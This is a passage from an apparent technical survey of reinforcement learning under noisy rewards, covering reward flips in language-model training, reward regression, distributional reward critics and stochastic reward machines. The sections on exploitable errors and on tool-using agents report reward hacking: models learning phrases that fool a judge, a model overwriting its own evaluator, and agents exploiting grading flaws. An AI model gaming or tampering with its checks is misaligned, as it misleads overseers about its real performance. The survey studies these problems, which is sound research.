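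Flipping the rewards of a whole group together is a mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of 20% the average advantage is still $0.8-0.2=0.6$ times the correct one. Flipping each answer's reward separately was more harmful. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score averaged 86.4% with separate flips, 89.1% with whole-group flips and 90.0% without noise, although the result for separate flips comes from only two runs. One likely reason is that separate flips can give different rewards to equally correct answers. If all eight answers in a group are correct, a single false rejection gives the rejected answer an advantage of −2.65, whereas flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and every advantage at zero.

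Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judges that read the code and predicted the results. Training raised the model's score from 48.7% to a best of 87.1% with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 70.4% with one of 4 billion, based on one run each.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion. They found correct labels in training data that earlier work had described as 100% wrong. After they removed these, training on the wrong labels gave results 8% to 10% worse on maths benchmarks than training on clean data. Real human labelling errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% on a task where the model turns questions into database queries.

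Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the type of noise. Plesner and colleagues redraw the flips each time a prompt returns, so the errors average out. A wrong reference answer, however, stays the same each time, so the verifier always rejects correct answers to that question and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference. The two error rates for that question therefore add up to more than 1, even if the average rates over all questions are low. A correction that uses one pair of rates for every question cannot fix this. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on such labels even when given the true noise rates.

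The effect of noisy rewards also depends on the model. In earlier studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, after training with flipped rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the problems, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of each. Results with Qwen models on older benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the effects of noise, and three of the four models that Cai and colleagues trained are Qwen models.

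### Errors the model can exploit

Scaling within a group removes the offset only if the offset is the same for every answer in the group. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one contains a phrase that leads the judge to accept it. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Training makes the phrase more common, so a false-positive rate that was low at the start rises.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the word "python" caused the checker to accept wrong answers. The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. In a study with a real judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

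Cai and colleagues note that their guarantees fail when the verifier's errors depend on style, and they recommend combining their corrections with a more robust verifier. Their test with different answer formats does not show whether the corrections work when a model can exploit such errors, because it varied only the false-negative rate, and a model gains nothing by triggering false negatives. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

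### From one answer to many steps

A language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, but it gets a single reward at the end and its answer does not affect the next prompt, so training is close to a one-shot problem. Rad and colleagues treat each type of answer as one option in a bandit problem. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) models single-turn training in a similar way. The model collects the false bonus $e_-$ once per answer, however long, whereas the agent in the room with the door could collect it again by waiting.

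The bonus matters again if the verifier rewards each step. If it accepts wrong steps at a rate of 0.1 and rejects correct ones at a rate of 0.3, a correct step earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Three correct steps then earn 2.1 on average, and adding ten useless steps at 0.1 each raises the total to 3.1. Subtracting a group average lowers both totals by the same amount, so the longer answer still scores higher.

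Cai and colleagues extend both corrections to step rewards but report no experiments with these extensions. The backward correction gives both answers their true total of 3. The forward correction gives a correct step an average weight of 0 and a wrong step an average weight of −0.6, so it discourages useless steps but gives three correct steps no more weight on average than stopping at once.

Agents that use tools can also influence the verifier's errors. Their actions determine which situations it judges, and some agents can tamper with it directly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. They found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents over many steps. The evidence so far comes from audits of agents and their test environments. In one audit,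 13 leading models exploited grading flaws in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

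## Replacing the observed reward with a learned prediction

Surrogate and peer rewards are adjusted versions of each observed reward, so they keep its randomness and usually add more. An agent that gets many readings from similar situations can pool them by training a reward model, which predicts the reward from the state and usually the action. The agent then learns from the predictions. Predicting the average reward removes zero-mean noise, and predicting the most common reward can also remove some biased noise.

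### Averaging out zero-mean noise

Zero-mean noise does not change the values Q-learning converges to, but it makes the estimates fluctuate along the way. A smaller learning rate steadies them but slows learning. Pendrith and Ryan (1997), in *Estimator Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adjusting the rate separately for each estimate. The rate goes up when successive errors have the same sign, because the estimate is then probably too high or too low. It goes down when the errors alternate in sign or show no pattern, because they are then probably noise. In a test with a constant signal and uniform noise, a rate of $1/n$ was more accurate than this method. In another test, where the signal's mean changed partway through, the $1/n$ rate took far longer to catch up than the adaptive one. Moreno, Martín and colleagues, in *Noisy reinforcements in Reinforcement Learning*, also added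 a random signal to the rewards, in small gridworlds.

In all of these methods one learning rate does two jobs. It averages out the noise in the rewards, and it controls how fast the agent takes in new estimates for later states. Romoff, Piché and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. They train a reward model $\hat R(s)$ by regression, which means minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the observed rewards. The value estimate then learns from the prediction instead of the reading:

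$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[\hat R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

With a table of states, the prediction is the average of the $N$ rewards observed so far in state $s$. If the reward and the value of the next state are uncorrelated, the variance of the update's target falls from

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{N}+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))$$

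The randomness of the next state remains, because the model only averages rewards.

In the room with the door, the sensor's errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the value of the next state is fixed and the learning rate stays at 0.5, a value estimate that learns from individual readings keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.15, however long the agent trains. An estimate that learns from the average of 400 readings is accurate to about 0.1. This advantage shrinks if the learning rate falls over time, because the updates then average the readings too.

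Romoff and colleagues first tested the reward model on chains of 5 and 10 states, where the agent always moves right and each state gives its reward with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Over 100 episodes, the value estimates were more accurate with the model than without it, even at high learning rates. The agent had no choices to make, so this test measures the accuracy of value estimates, not the quality of a policy.

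They then used A2C, which trains a policy together with a value estimate, to train agents on six Atari games for 10 million steps, with Gaussian noise added to rewards between −1 and 1. The noise affects every step, so at $\gamma=0.99$ a standard deviation of 0.4 per step gives the discounted total a standard deviation of about 2.8, while a single scoring event is worth at most 1. The table gives the average score with the reward model as a percentage of the better of two baselines: plain A2C, and A2C that also learns to predict rewards but does not use the predictions in its updates.

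| Game | No noise | SD 0.1 | SD 0.2 | SD 0.3 | SD 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 123 | 139 | 393 | 237 | 171 |
| Breakout | 99 | 115 | 200 | 743 | 1,918 |
| Pong | 100 | 121 | 99 | 1,015 | 115 |
| Qbert | 63 | 90 | 173 | 452 | 547 |
| Seaquest | 72 | 91 | 92 | 157 | 173 |
| SpaceInvaders | 92 | 106 | 136 | 169 | 217 |
| Average | 91 | 111 | 182 | 462 | 524 |

Without noise, the reward model mostly hurts performance because it replaces exact rewards with imperfect predictions. With heavy noise it helps in every game, though the averages overstate the improvement. At the highest noise level, Breakout alone raises the average from 245% to 524%. Percentages also mean little in Pong, where scores can be negative or close to zero, which may explain why the figure jumps to 1,015% and then falls back. Each figure is based on three runs. Training occasionally diverged when the reward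 model started badly, so Romoff and colleagues blended its predictions with the noisy rewards for the first fifth of training.

### Why an average keeps the bias

The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean observed reward. With the biased sensor in the room, the mean for waiting is 0.2, so the agent still waits. Its reward estimates vary less than before, but they remain biased.

Chen and colleagues say that reward regression can handle noise if the observed reward has mean $\omega_0 r+\omega_1$, with $\omega_0>0$, and if positive rewards stay positive on average and negative rewards stay negative. The sign requirement rules out the room example, but it is not enough when the agent controls the length of an episode, because adding a constant to every reward can change the best plan without changing any signs. Suppose each step of waiting gives a reward of $-1$ and leaving gives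 $-3$ once. Leaving at once is better than waiting all 20 steps, but if the noise adds 0.9 to every reward, waiting appears to total $-2$ and leaving $-2.1$.

### Rewards with extreme values

Averages are also unreliable when extreme rewards are common enough to dominate them. Nine readings, eight of −1 and one of 1,000, have a mean of about 110. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study rewards whose variance may be infinite, assuming only that $|r|^{1+\epsilon}$ has a finite mean for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, where $\epsilon=1$ is the case of finite variance. To make an estimate 100 times less likely to fall outside its margin of error, an agent that uses plain averages must widen the margin about 10 times at $\epsilon=1$ and about 22 times at $\epsilon=0.5$. Two other estimators need a much smaller increase, which depends on the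 logarithm of the error probability. The median of means splits the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. With three blocks of three, the nine readings above have block means of −1, −1 and about 333, so the estimate is −1. The truncated mean counts any reading above a threshold as zero, and raises the threshold as readings accumulate so that the resulting bias fades. The truncated mean suits Q-learning because the agent need not store its past rewards.

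With these estimators, regret over $T$ steps grows at worst as $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the MDP, and Zhuang and Sui prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For a million steps, $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ is 10,000 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 1,000 at $\epsilon=1$. In two small MDPs with very heavy-tailed rewards, averaged over 30 runs, their algorithms found better policies than ordinary Q-learning, which settled too early on a poor one. A neural-network version also beat fixed reward clipping on MountainCar, a simple driving task, over 24 runs. The algorithms require $\epsilon$ to be known in advance, and they don't correct for noise that shifts the mean reward.

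### Predicting the most common reward

Chen and colleagues keep the reward model but train it to predict how often each reward level appears for a given state and action. Their distributional reward critic then takes the most frequent level as the true one. This is the same majority vote used to estimate a confusion matrix, but the frequencies come from a neural network, which can combine evidence from similar states and actions.

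For continuous rewards, the original confusion matrix treats each interval of the reward range as a single level. Chen and colleagues also divide the range into $n_r$ intervals, or bins, of equal width $\ell$, but their version keeps a reward's position within its bin. If the true reward $r$ lies in bin $y$, the noise picks an observed bin $\tilde y$ with the probabilities in row $y$ of the matrix and shifts the reward by a whole number of bins:

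$$\tilde r=r+(\tilde y-y)\,\ell$$

Chen and colleagues show that such a matrix can approximate any noise that stays within the reward range, with an error of at most one bin width.

The critic receives a state and an action and gives a probability for each bin. It trains as a classifier, with the observed bins as labels and cross-entropy as the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed bin. With unlimited data for every state and action and a flexible enough network, its probabilities match the row of the matrix for the true reward. The agent then moves each observed reward into the most likely bin, $\hat y$:

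$$\hat r=\tilde r+(\hat y-\tilde y)\,\ell$$

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 in five bins of width 2, numbered 0 to 4. An action's true reward is 7.3, which is in bin 3. The noise leaves the reward in that bin with probability 0.4 and moves it to each of the other bins with probability 0.15. The agent might observe 1.3, which is in bin 0. The critic has learned that bin 3 is the most likely, so the corrected reward is $1.3+(3-0)\times2=7.3$. Every other observed reward for this action is also corrected to 7.3. Reward regression would converge to the mean observed reward, 5.8. Surrogate rewards would average 7.3 but vary from one observation to the next.

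This noise can also reverse the order of two rewards. With the same five bins, suppose half of all readings move to a bin chosen uniformly at random. A true reward of 5.9 then has a mean reading of 5.9, since its bin is in the middle of the range. A true reward of 6.1 is at the bottom of the next bin, so its mean reading is 5.1. Regression therefore ranks the worse action higher, while the critic recovers both rewards exactly.

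### Choosing the number of bins

An agent rarely knows how many bins the noise uses. If the critic in the example used four bins of width 2.5, it would change the reading of 1.3 to 6.3 and leave a false 5.3 unchanged, because 5.3 and 7.3 would share a bin. Ten bins would correct both readings to 7.3, since each original bin splits exactly in two, but the critic would have more probabilities to learn from the same data. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a multiple of the true number of bins almost always did worse than using the true number.

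The general version of the critic uses the loss to choose the number of bins. For a single true reward, the noise produces at most $n_r$ different readings. Wide bins merge some of these readings, which simplifies the distribution and lowers the loss. Once every possible reading has its own bin, extra bins stay empty and the loss stops rising. The algorithm therefore trains several critics with different numbers of bins. In each round, it measures how much the loss increases from each critic to the next, in order of bin count, and votes for the last critic before these increases begin to grow. Older votes count for less, and the critic with the most votes corrects the rewards.

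For this comparison, Chen and colleagues use an ordinal cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss $H$ for each reading by a weight that grows with the distance between the predicted and observed bins:

$$\left(1+\frac{|\hat y-\tilde y|}{n-1}\right)H$$

With $n=5$ bins, a prediction three bins away from the reading gets a weight of 1.75, whereas ordinary cross-entropy ignores this distance. The proof that the critic recovers the true reward uses the ordinary loss, and the result would not always hold if the critic trained on the ordinal loss. Distant readings would count up to double, so a false level at the far end of the range could outrank the true one if it appeared more than half as often.

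For some noise patterns, the lowest achievable cross-entropy can fall as the number of bins increases towards $n_r$, although Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that it never does. Suppose the range is 0 to 4 with four true bins, and a reward of 1.5 appears as 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The lowest loss is 0.69 with two bins, 0.39 with three and 1.01 with four, because the middle bin of the three covers both common readings, 1.5 and 2.5. Given these losses, the voting rule would choose three bins and leave the false readings of 2.5 uncorrected. This problem is less likely when the noise is spread evenly over the bins, as in the experiments.

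The general version also estimates the reward range, using the 1st to the 99th percentile of recent readings to exclude outliers. In a task where success is rare, this could exclude the reward for succeeding too.

### Results with shuffled bins

Chen and colleagues moved a share $\omega$ of rewards to random bins. In CartPole, with its two reward levels, the critic scored highest at all four noise levels from 0.1 to 0.4. At a noise level of 0.3, it scored 435, compared with 385 for reward regression and 352 for surrogate rewards that used the true matrix. In Pendulum at $\omega=0.7$, the critic that knew the bins averaged −149, the general version −178, surrogate rewards with the true matrix −291, and the uncorrected algorithm −323.

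The main tests use four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with PPO as the learning algorithm. They cover each robot with 6, 10 and 16 bins at four noise levels, which makes 48 settings, each averaged over 50 runs. The table gives the true scores with 10 bins at the lowest and highest noise levels.

| Noise | Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
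| 0.1 | Plain PPO | 2,710 | 2,522 | 2,030 | −17.0 |
| 0.1 | Reward regression | 2,707 | 2,625 | 2,311 | −22.6 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, true matrix | 2,645 | 2,196 | 1,935 | −16.1 |
| 0.1 | Critic, known bins | 2,629 | 2,739 | 1,997 | −5.1 |
| 0.1 | Critic, general | 2,843 | 2,528 | 2,097 | −8.2 |
| 0.7 | Plain PPO | 1,448 | 102 | 1,011 | −73.8 |
| 0.7 | Reward regression | 1,380 | 150 | 1,051 | −126.0 |
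| 0.7 | Surrogate, true matrix | 2,338 | 134 | 409 | −27.1 |
| 0.7 | Critic, known bins | 2,714 | 1,373 | 1,960 | −11.8 |
| 0.7 | Critic, general | 2,438 | 1,618 | 1,849 | −40.0 |

Like the general critic, plain PPO and reward regression need no information about the noise, so they are the fair comparisons for it. Against these two, the general critic's score is the best or within 5% of the best in 44 of the 48 settings. When all five methods are compared, the critic with known bins scores this well in 38 settings, the general critic in 24, reward regression in 11, surrogate rewards in 6 and plain PPO in 3. The general critic also trains quickly, taking 34 minutes per run compared with 26 for plain PPO.

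Surrogate rewards did poorly even with the true matrix. Plain PPO beat them in all 12 Walker2d settings and in 8 of the 12 HalfCheetah settings. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the method using only the observed reward and ignoring the state and action. For this type of noise, the surrogate is calculated by subtracting a constant from the observed reward and multiplying the result by $1/(1-\omega)$. At $\omega=0.7$ this magnifies the true differences and the noise by the same factor of 3.3, so good actions are no easier to recognise.

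In HalfCheetah with 6 bins and $\omega=0.1$, the version of the critic with known bins scored 2,397, below plain PPO's 2,535. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the true rewards fell into the same few bins, and suspect that the critic had learned to predict the same bin every time. The agent would then get no extra reward for reaching a better bin. The general version avoided this problem in some settings, possibly because a wrong number of bins made its early behaviour more random.

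These tests suit the critic because the noise follows its model of whole-bin shifts. They also satisfy its main condition, since with 10 bins and $\omega=0.7$, at least 30% of readings stay in the true bin and each other bin receives less than 8%.

### Results with continuous noise

Chen and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise that do not depend on the bins. One is Gaussian, and the other replaces a share of the rewards with uniform random numbers. Across 44 settings with 20 runs each, the general critic was the best or within 5% of the best in 35, while plain PPO and reward regression each did so in fewer than half. Several of the critic's losses came under mild noise. When 10% of rewards were replaced by numbers between −1 and 1, plain PPO scored higher than the critic on three of the four robots: 2,859 against 2,652 on Hopper, 2,889 against 2,678 on HalfCheetah and 2,212 against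 2,045 on Walker2d. Only the gap on Hopper is more than twice its standard error. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, plain PPO also led on HalfCheetah, by 3,097 to 2,821, and on Reacher, by −9.2 to −10.9.

The correction may explain some of these losses. The corrected reward always falls in the predicted bin, which limits the error to one bin width if that bin is right. But a nearly correct reading can fall just across a bin boundary. With bins of width 2, a true reward of 7.9 that is observed as 8.1 can be corrected to 6.1, which increases the error from 0.2 to 1.8.

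### When the most common reward is not the true one

The critic recovers the true reward only if the true bin appears most often for each state and action. This condition fails in the original room, as it did for majority voting, so the critic replaces every reading for waiting with +1.

Noise that averages to zero can also bias the critic. Suppose a sensor reads 1 too low on 75% of tries and 3 too high on the rest. Regression recovers the true reward, as ordinary Q-learning would, but the critic settles on a value 1 too low. If only one action has this noise, the error can change which action looks best.

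A random true reward causes the same problem even when the sensor is perfect. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 1. The first is worth 3 on average, but its most common reward is 0. The critic replaces each reward of 10 with 0, as if it were a sensor error, so the agent chooses the second action and earns 2 less per step on average. The general version can avoid this mistake when the next state reveals the outcome, because its critic also takes the next state as input. For instance, if the agent visibly has more money after a win, the critic can learn that 10 is the usual reward for that outcome. If both outcomes lead to the same next state, the critic cannot distinguish a lucky reward from a faulty reading.

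## Noisy rewards that depend on history: stochastic reward machines

Suppose a delivery robot, whose state is only its position, earns about 1 for reaching the office with a parcel and nothing for reaching it without one. The position and action are the same in both cases, so the reward depends on what the robot did earlier. Reward models that use only the current step cannot represent this dependence. If the robot has a parcel on 30% of its visits, regression predicts 0.3 for every visit.

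### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps track of the relevant past. It reads labels, which list the events that matter for the task, such as a pick-up or an arrival at the office. Each label moves the machine from one state to another and produces a reward. The delivery task needs two states, "empty" and "loaded". A pick-up moves the machine from empty to loaded and gives a reward of 0. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 in the loaded state and 0 in the empty state.

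The robot's position and the machine's state together contain everything the reward depends on, so Q-learning works on these pairs. A version called QRM keeps a separate Q-table for each machine state $v$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with label $\ell$, it updates every table:

$$Q^{v}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q^{v}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\sigma(v,\ell)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{v'}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\sigma(v,\ell)$ is the machine's reward for label $\ell$ in state $v$, and $v'$ is its next state. So when the robot visits the office once without a parcel, it also learns what reward it would have received with one.

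The designer can write the machine by hand, or the agent can infer it from traces, which are the sequences of labels and rewards from its episodes. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) describes an agent that does this through experiments. Another method, JIRP, uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces the traces. Both methods infer machines with a fixed reward on each transition.

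*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, explains why such methods fail when rewards are noisy. If the robot repeats the same events and receives 0.93 the first time and 1.08 the second, no reward machine fits both traces, because a machine always gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels. If no sequence of events repeats, some machine does fit, but it has to use irrelevant differences between the traces to fit the noise. For example, it might have extra states that count the steps from the depot to the office. Such a machine keeps growing as new traces arrive.

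### Random outputs with a known bound

Like an ordinary reward machine, a stochastic reward machine has deterministic transitions, but each transition outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. Formally, it is a tuple $(V,v_I,2^P,O,\delta,\sigma)$, where $V$ is a finite set of states, $v_I$ is the starting state, each label in $2^P$ is a set of events from $P$, and $O$ is a finite set of reward distributions. In state $v$, label $\ell$ moves the machine to $\delta(v,\ell)$, and the agent receives a reward drawn from the distribution $\sigma(v,\ell)$ in $O$. Corazza and colleagues consider distributions over bounded intervals.

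They prove that two machines have the same optimal policy if their mean rewards agree after every sequence of labels, so the agent needs to learn only the means. Like reward regression, the method therefore handles zero-mean noise but does not correct biased noise.

The agent must know a bound $\epsilon_c$ on the noise, equal to half the width of the widest output interval. This might come from a sensor's stated measurement error. A trace is consistent with a machine if every reward $r_i$ in it is close enough to the mean $\mu_i$ that the machine predicts for that step:

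$$|r_i-\mu_i|\le\epsilon_c$$

Two output intervals that fit together inside an interval of width $2\epsilon_c$ must also have the same mean, so that noise does not hide the difference between two rewards. For example, uniform rewards on $[0,1]$ and on $[0.1,0.2]$ violate this assumption.

A sensor that adds the same range of noise to every reward always satisfies the assumption, because two different intervals of width $2\epsilon_c$ cannot both fit inside one interval of that width. Rewards with nearly equal means can still be told apart, but it takes longer. Suppose the reward for delivering one kind of parcel is uniformly distributed between 0.90 and 1.10, and the reward for another between 0.91 and 1.11. Only readings more than 0.2 apart prove that the two differ, and it takes about 33 deliveries of each kind to have an even chance of seeing such a pair.

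Noise that affects only some rewards is more dangerous. Suppose a delivery earns a reward between −0.2 and 2.2, and an empty-handed visit earns exactly 0. Then $\epsilon_c=1.2$, and 0 lies within the delivery's interval. A machine that outputs 1 for every visit to the office is therefore consistent with all the data, so the robot may never learn to fetch a parcel.

### Recognising two rewards as one output

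Suppose instead that a delivery pays between 0.9 and 1.1 and everything else pays exactly 0, so $\epsilon_c=0.1$. The agent starts with a one-state machine that pays 0 for every label, and then records three episodes of four steps:

| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | none, pick-up, none, office | 0, 0, 0, 0.93 |
| B | none, pick-up, none, office | 0, 0, 0, 1.08 |
| C | none, none, none, office | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

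Trace A contradicts the machine, which predicted 0 for the office. The agent can fix this by raising that output to 0.93. Trace B contradicts the new machine, because 1.08 is 0.15 above its prediction. One output $\mu$ can still account for both deliveries if it is within 0.1 of each reward:

$$0.98\le\mu\le1.03$$

The agent therefore treats 0.93 and 1.08 as two samples of the same output and estimates its mean as their midpoint, 1.005.

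Trace C requires a new machine with a second state, because with one state, the output for the office would have to be within 0.1 of 0, 0.93 and 1.08, which is impossible. The correct machine enters the second state after a pick-up, but the three traces also fit a machine that ignores pick-ups and switches state on every step without an event. If the agent infers that machine first, a delivery after a different number of uneventful steps will contradict it.

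Corazza and colleagues' algorithm, Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI), runs QRM with the current machine until a trace contradicts the machine, and then tries to fix the machine by shifting its outputs. If this fails, a constraint solver looks for a consistent machine with one state, then two, and so on, so it finds the smallest one. For each state and label, the solver must choose one next state and an output within $\epsilon_c$ of every reward observed on that transition in the contradicting traces.

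The search can take a lot of computation. One of the paper's test problems has five types of event and so 32 possible labels. For a machine with five states, the solver needs $5\times5\times32=800$ yes-or-no variables for the transitions alone, and more to follow each trace through the machine. The constraints also require the machine to fit every observed reward, so if a glitch makes the reward for one delivery read 5 after the same events as in trace A, no machine of any size fits.

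After each change, SRMI recalculates the outputs from all past traces consistent with the machine. It uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards because an average can be further from a reading than the noise bound allows. For example, if the bound is 0.1 and the readings are 0.90, 1.09, 1.09 and 1.09, the average is about 1.04, which is more than 0.1 from the lowest reading. For asymmetric noise, where the midpoint is biased, SRMI keeps two copies of the machine, one with midpoints to detect contradictions and one with averages to learn the policy.

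### What convergence requires

Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards. They assume that the noise satisfies the conditions above, that the agent keeps trying random actions, and that episodes are long enough. Every possible sequence of events then recurs, so for any faulty structure, SRMI eventually observes a trace that it cannot fit by shifting the structure's outputs. SRMI never returns to a structure it has abandoned, and there are finitely many structures up to a given size, so the structure eventually stops changing. Rewards that share an output must then have the same mean, and the midpoints converge to that mean.

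The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the episode length that guarantees it is enormous. For an environment with $|\mathcal M|$ states and a true machine with $|\mathcal T|$ states, the proof uses episodes of at least

$$2^{|\mathcal M|+1}(|\mathcal T|+1)-1$$

steps. For the two-state delivery machine on a five-by-five grid, this is about 200 million. Much shorter episodes were enough to learn good policies in the experiments.

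The paper also concludes that the policy converges to the best one, but this is less certain for the published algorithm, which resets all Q-values after every contradiction. According to the proof, contradictions that require small shifts never stop. They should become rarer, so the agent would spend less and less of its time relearning, but the Q-tables never settle permanently. Keeping the Q-values after a small shift would avoid this problem.

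### Mining and Harvest

The experiments compare SRMI with JIRP, which ignores noise, and with a baseline that averages it out. When a trace contradicts the baseline's machine, the agent repeats the same trajectory several times, averages the rewards and passes the averages to JIRP's inference method. This works only if the agent can repeat a trajectory on demand. Corazza and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on each problem.

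In Mining, the agent has to find equipment, collect gold or platinum and bring it to a market while avoiding traps. The payment varies with the purity of the ore and market prices. SRMI reached the best policy sooner than the baseline, which replayed each contradicting trajectory 20 times. JIRP ran out of time while inferring larger and larger machines.

In Harvest, the agent earns rewards for planting, watering, harvesting and selling in the right order. The condition of the field changes at random and affects the mean reward. Each label records the whole transition, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice. SRMI learned the best policy, but the baseline got stuck trying to collect just five samples of a trajectory, and JIRP again ran out of time. Without noise, all three algorithms did equally well on both problems.

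These results show the advantage of not having to replay trajectories, but neither problem tests what happens if the noise bound is wrong. In the delivery example, a bound of 0.05 would make traces A and B impossible to reconcile. With a bound of 0.6, a single output of 0.54 for the office would fit all three traces, so the agent would not add a second state.

### Random transitions in the machine

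In a stochastic reward machine, the labels determine the machine's state. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In a probabilistic reward machine, each pair of state and label has a fixed reward, but the next state is random. In the paper's example, a robot takes coffee to an office, but 10% of the time the coffee is weak and the robot gets no reward for delivering it. After the robot collects coffee, the machine moves to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 and to a "weak coffee" state otherwise.

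A hidden state can link several rewards. If the robot served two offices from the same weak pot, both would reject it, but a stochastic reward machine would treat the two rejections as independent. Velasquez and colleagues, however, assume that rewards take finitely many values, so their model does not cover continuous noise like that in the delivery example.

Learning the machine takes many samples. The agent has to reproduce chosen label sequences repeatedly, and it trains a separate set of Q-values to do so. It then compares how often each reward follows two sequences. With $N$ runs of each and $M$ samples in total, it treats them as different if the frequencies of some reward differ by more than

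$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M^3)}{N}}$$

At $M=100{,}000$, telling a 90% success rate from a 100% one takes about 7,000 runs of each sequence.

The problem is easier if the agent can see the machine's state and has to learn only the transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with an algorithm that plans for the most favourable model consistent with the data. Doing this exactly involves a type of problem that is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm uses a slightly larger set of models for which planning is efficient. With $O$ environment states, $A$ actions, $Q$ machine states and at most $E$ relevant labels per machine state, regret over $T$ steps grows at most as $\sqrt{(Q^2E+O^2A)T}$, compared with $QO\sqrt{AT}$ for a standard algorithm that ignores the machine's structure. Both bounds omit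 logarithms and a shared factor for travel time between states. For $O=100$, $A=4$, $Q=8$ and $E=4$, the new bound is about eight times smaller.

### Unreliable event labels

All of these methods assume the labels are correct. If a sensor misses the pick-up in trace A, its labels match those in trace C, but the rewards are 0.93 and 0. SRMI cannot find any machine that fits both traces.

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of correct labels but assume that the designer provides the machine and the agent sees true rewards during training. They show that the task becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the agent doesn't know the machine's state and has to act on its beliefs about it. Using the most likely label at each step is risky because one mistake can carry over to all later states.

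An agent can also update its probabilities wrongly if it treats repeated errors as independent. In one of the paper's examples, a mining robot believes that a cell of worthless pyrite contains gold with probability 0.6. If it digs there five times and treats each dig as new evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to $1-0.4^5\approx0.99$, although it has learned nothing new. Li and colleagues avoid this by training an additional model to predict the reward machine's state directly from the whole history.

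Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, learn the machine as well. Their agent is given the rates at which each sensor misses events or reports false ones, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an event happened. If an event occurs on 5% of steps and the sensor is right 95% of the time, the probability after a detection is only 0.5. The agent samples many possible versions of each trace from these probabilities. A logic-based learner then looks for a machine that is short and contradicts as few samples as possible, so unlike SRMI it can leave some contradictions unexplained. The method still needs reliable feedback on whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither.

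In a simulated office with one main source of label noise, agents trained this way often did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. They did worse on the noisiest version of one task and on the two noisiest versions of the hardest task. When every relevant sensor was noisy, training did not finish within 24 hours if detections were right only half the time. The practical limit was detections that were right about 75% of the time. Parać and colleagues leave machines with more than seven states to future work.

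*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to continuous environments by replacing the Q-table with neural networks trained by PPO. The extended method performed about as well as methods with handwritten reward machines and better than PPO with a recurrent neural network to remember the past.

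## Why these methods do not transfer directly to several learning agents

All the methods so far assume a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes the others, whose behaviour changes as they learn.

### Markov games and independent learners

In a Markov game, $m$ agents each choose an action at every step. The current state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ determine each agent $i$'s reward $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$ and the probabilities of the next state. If all agents have the same reward function, the game is fully cooperative.

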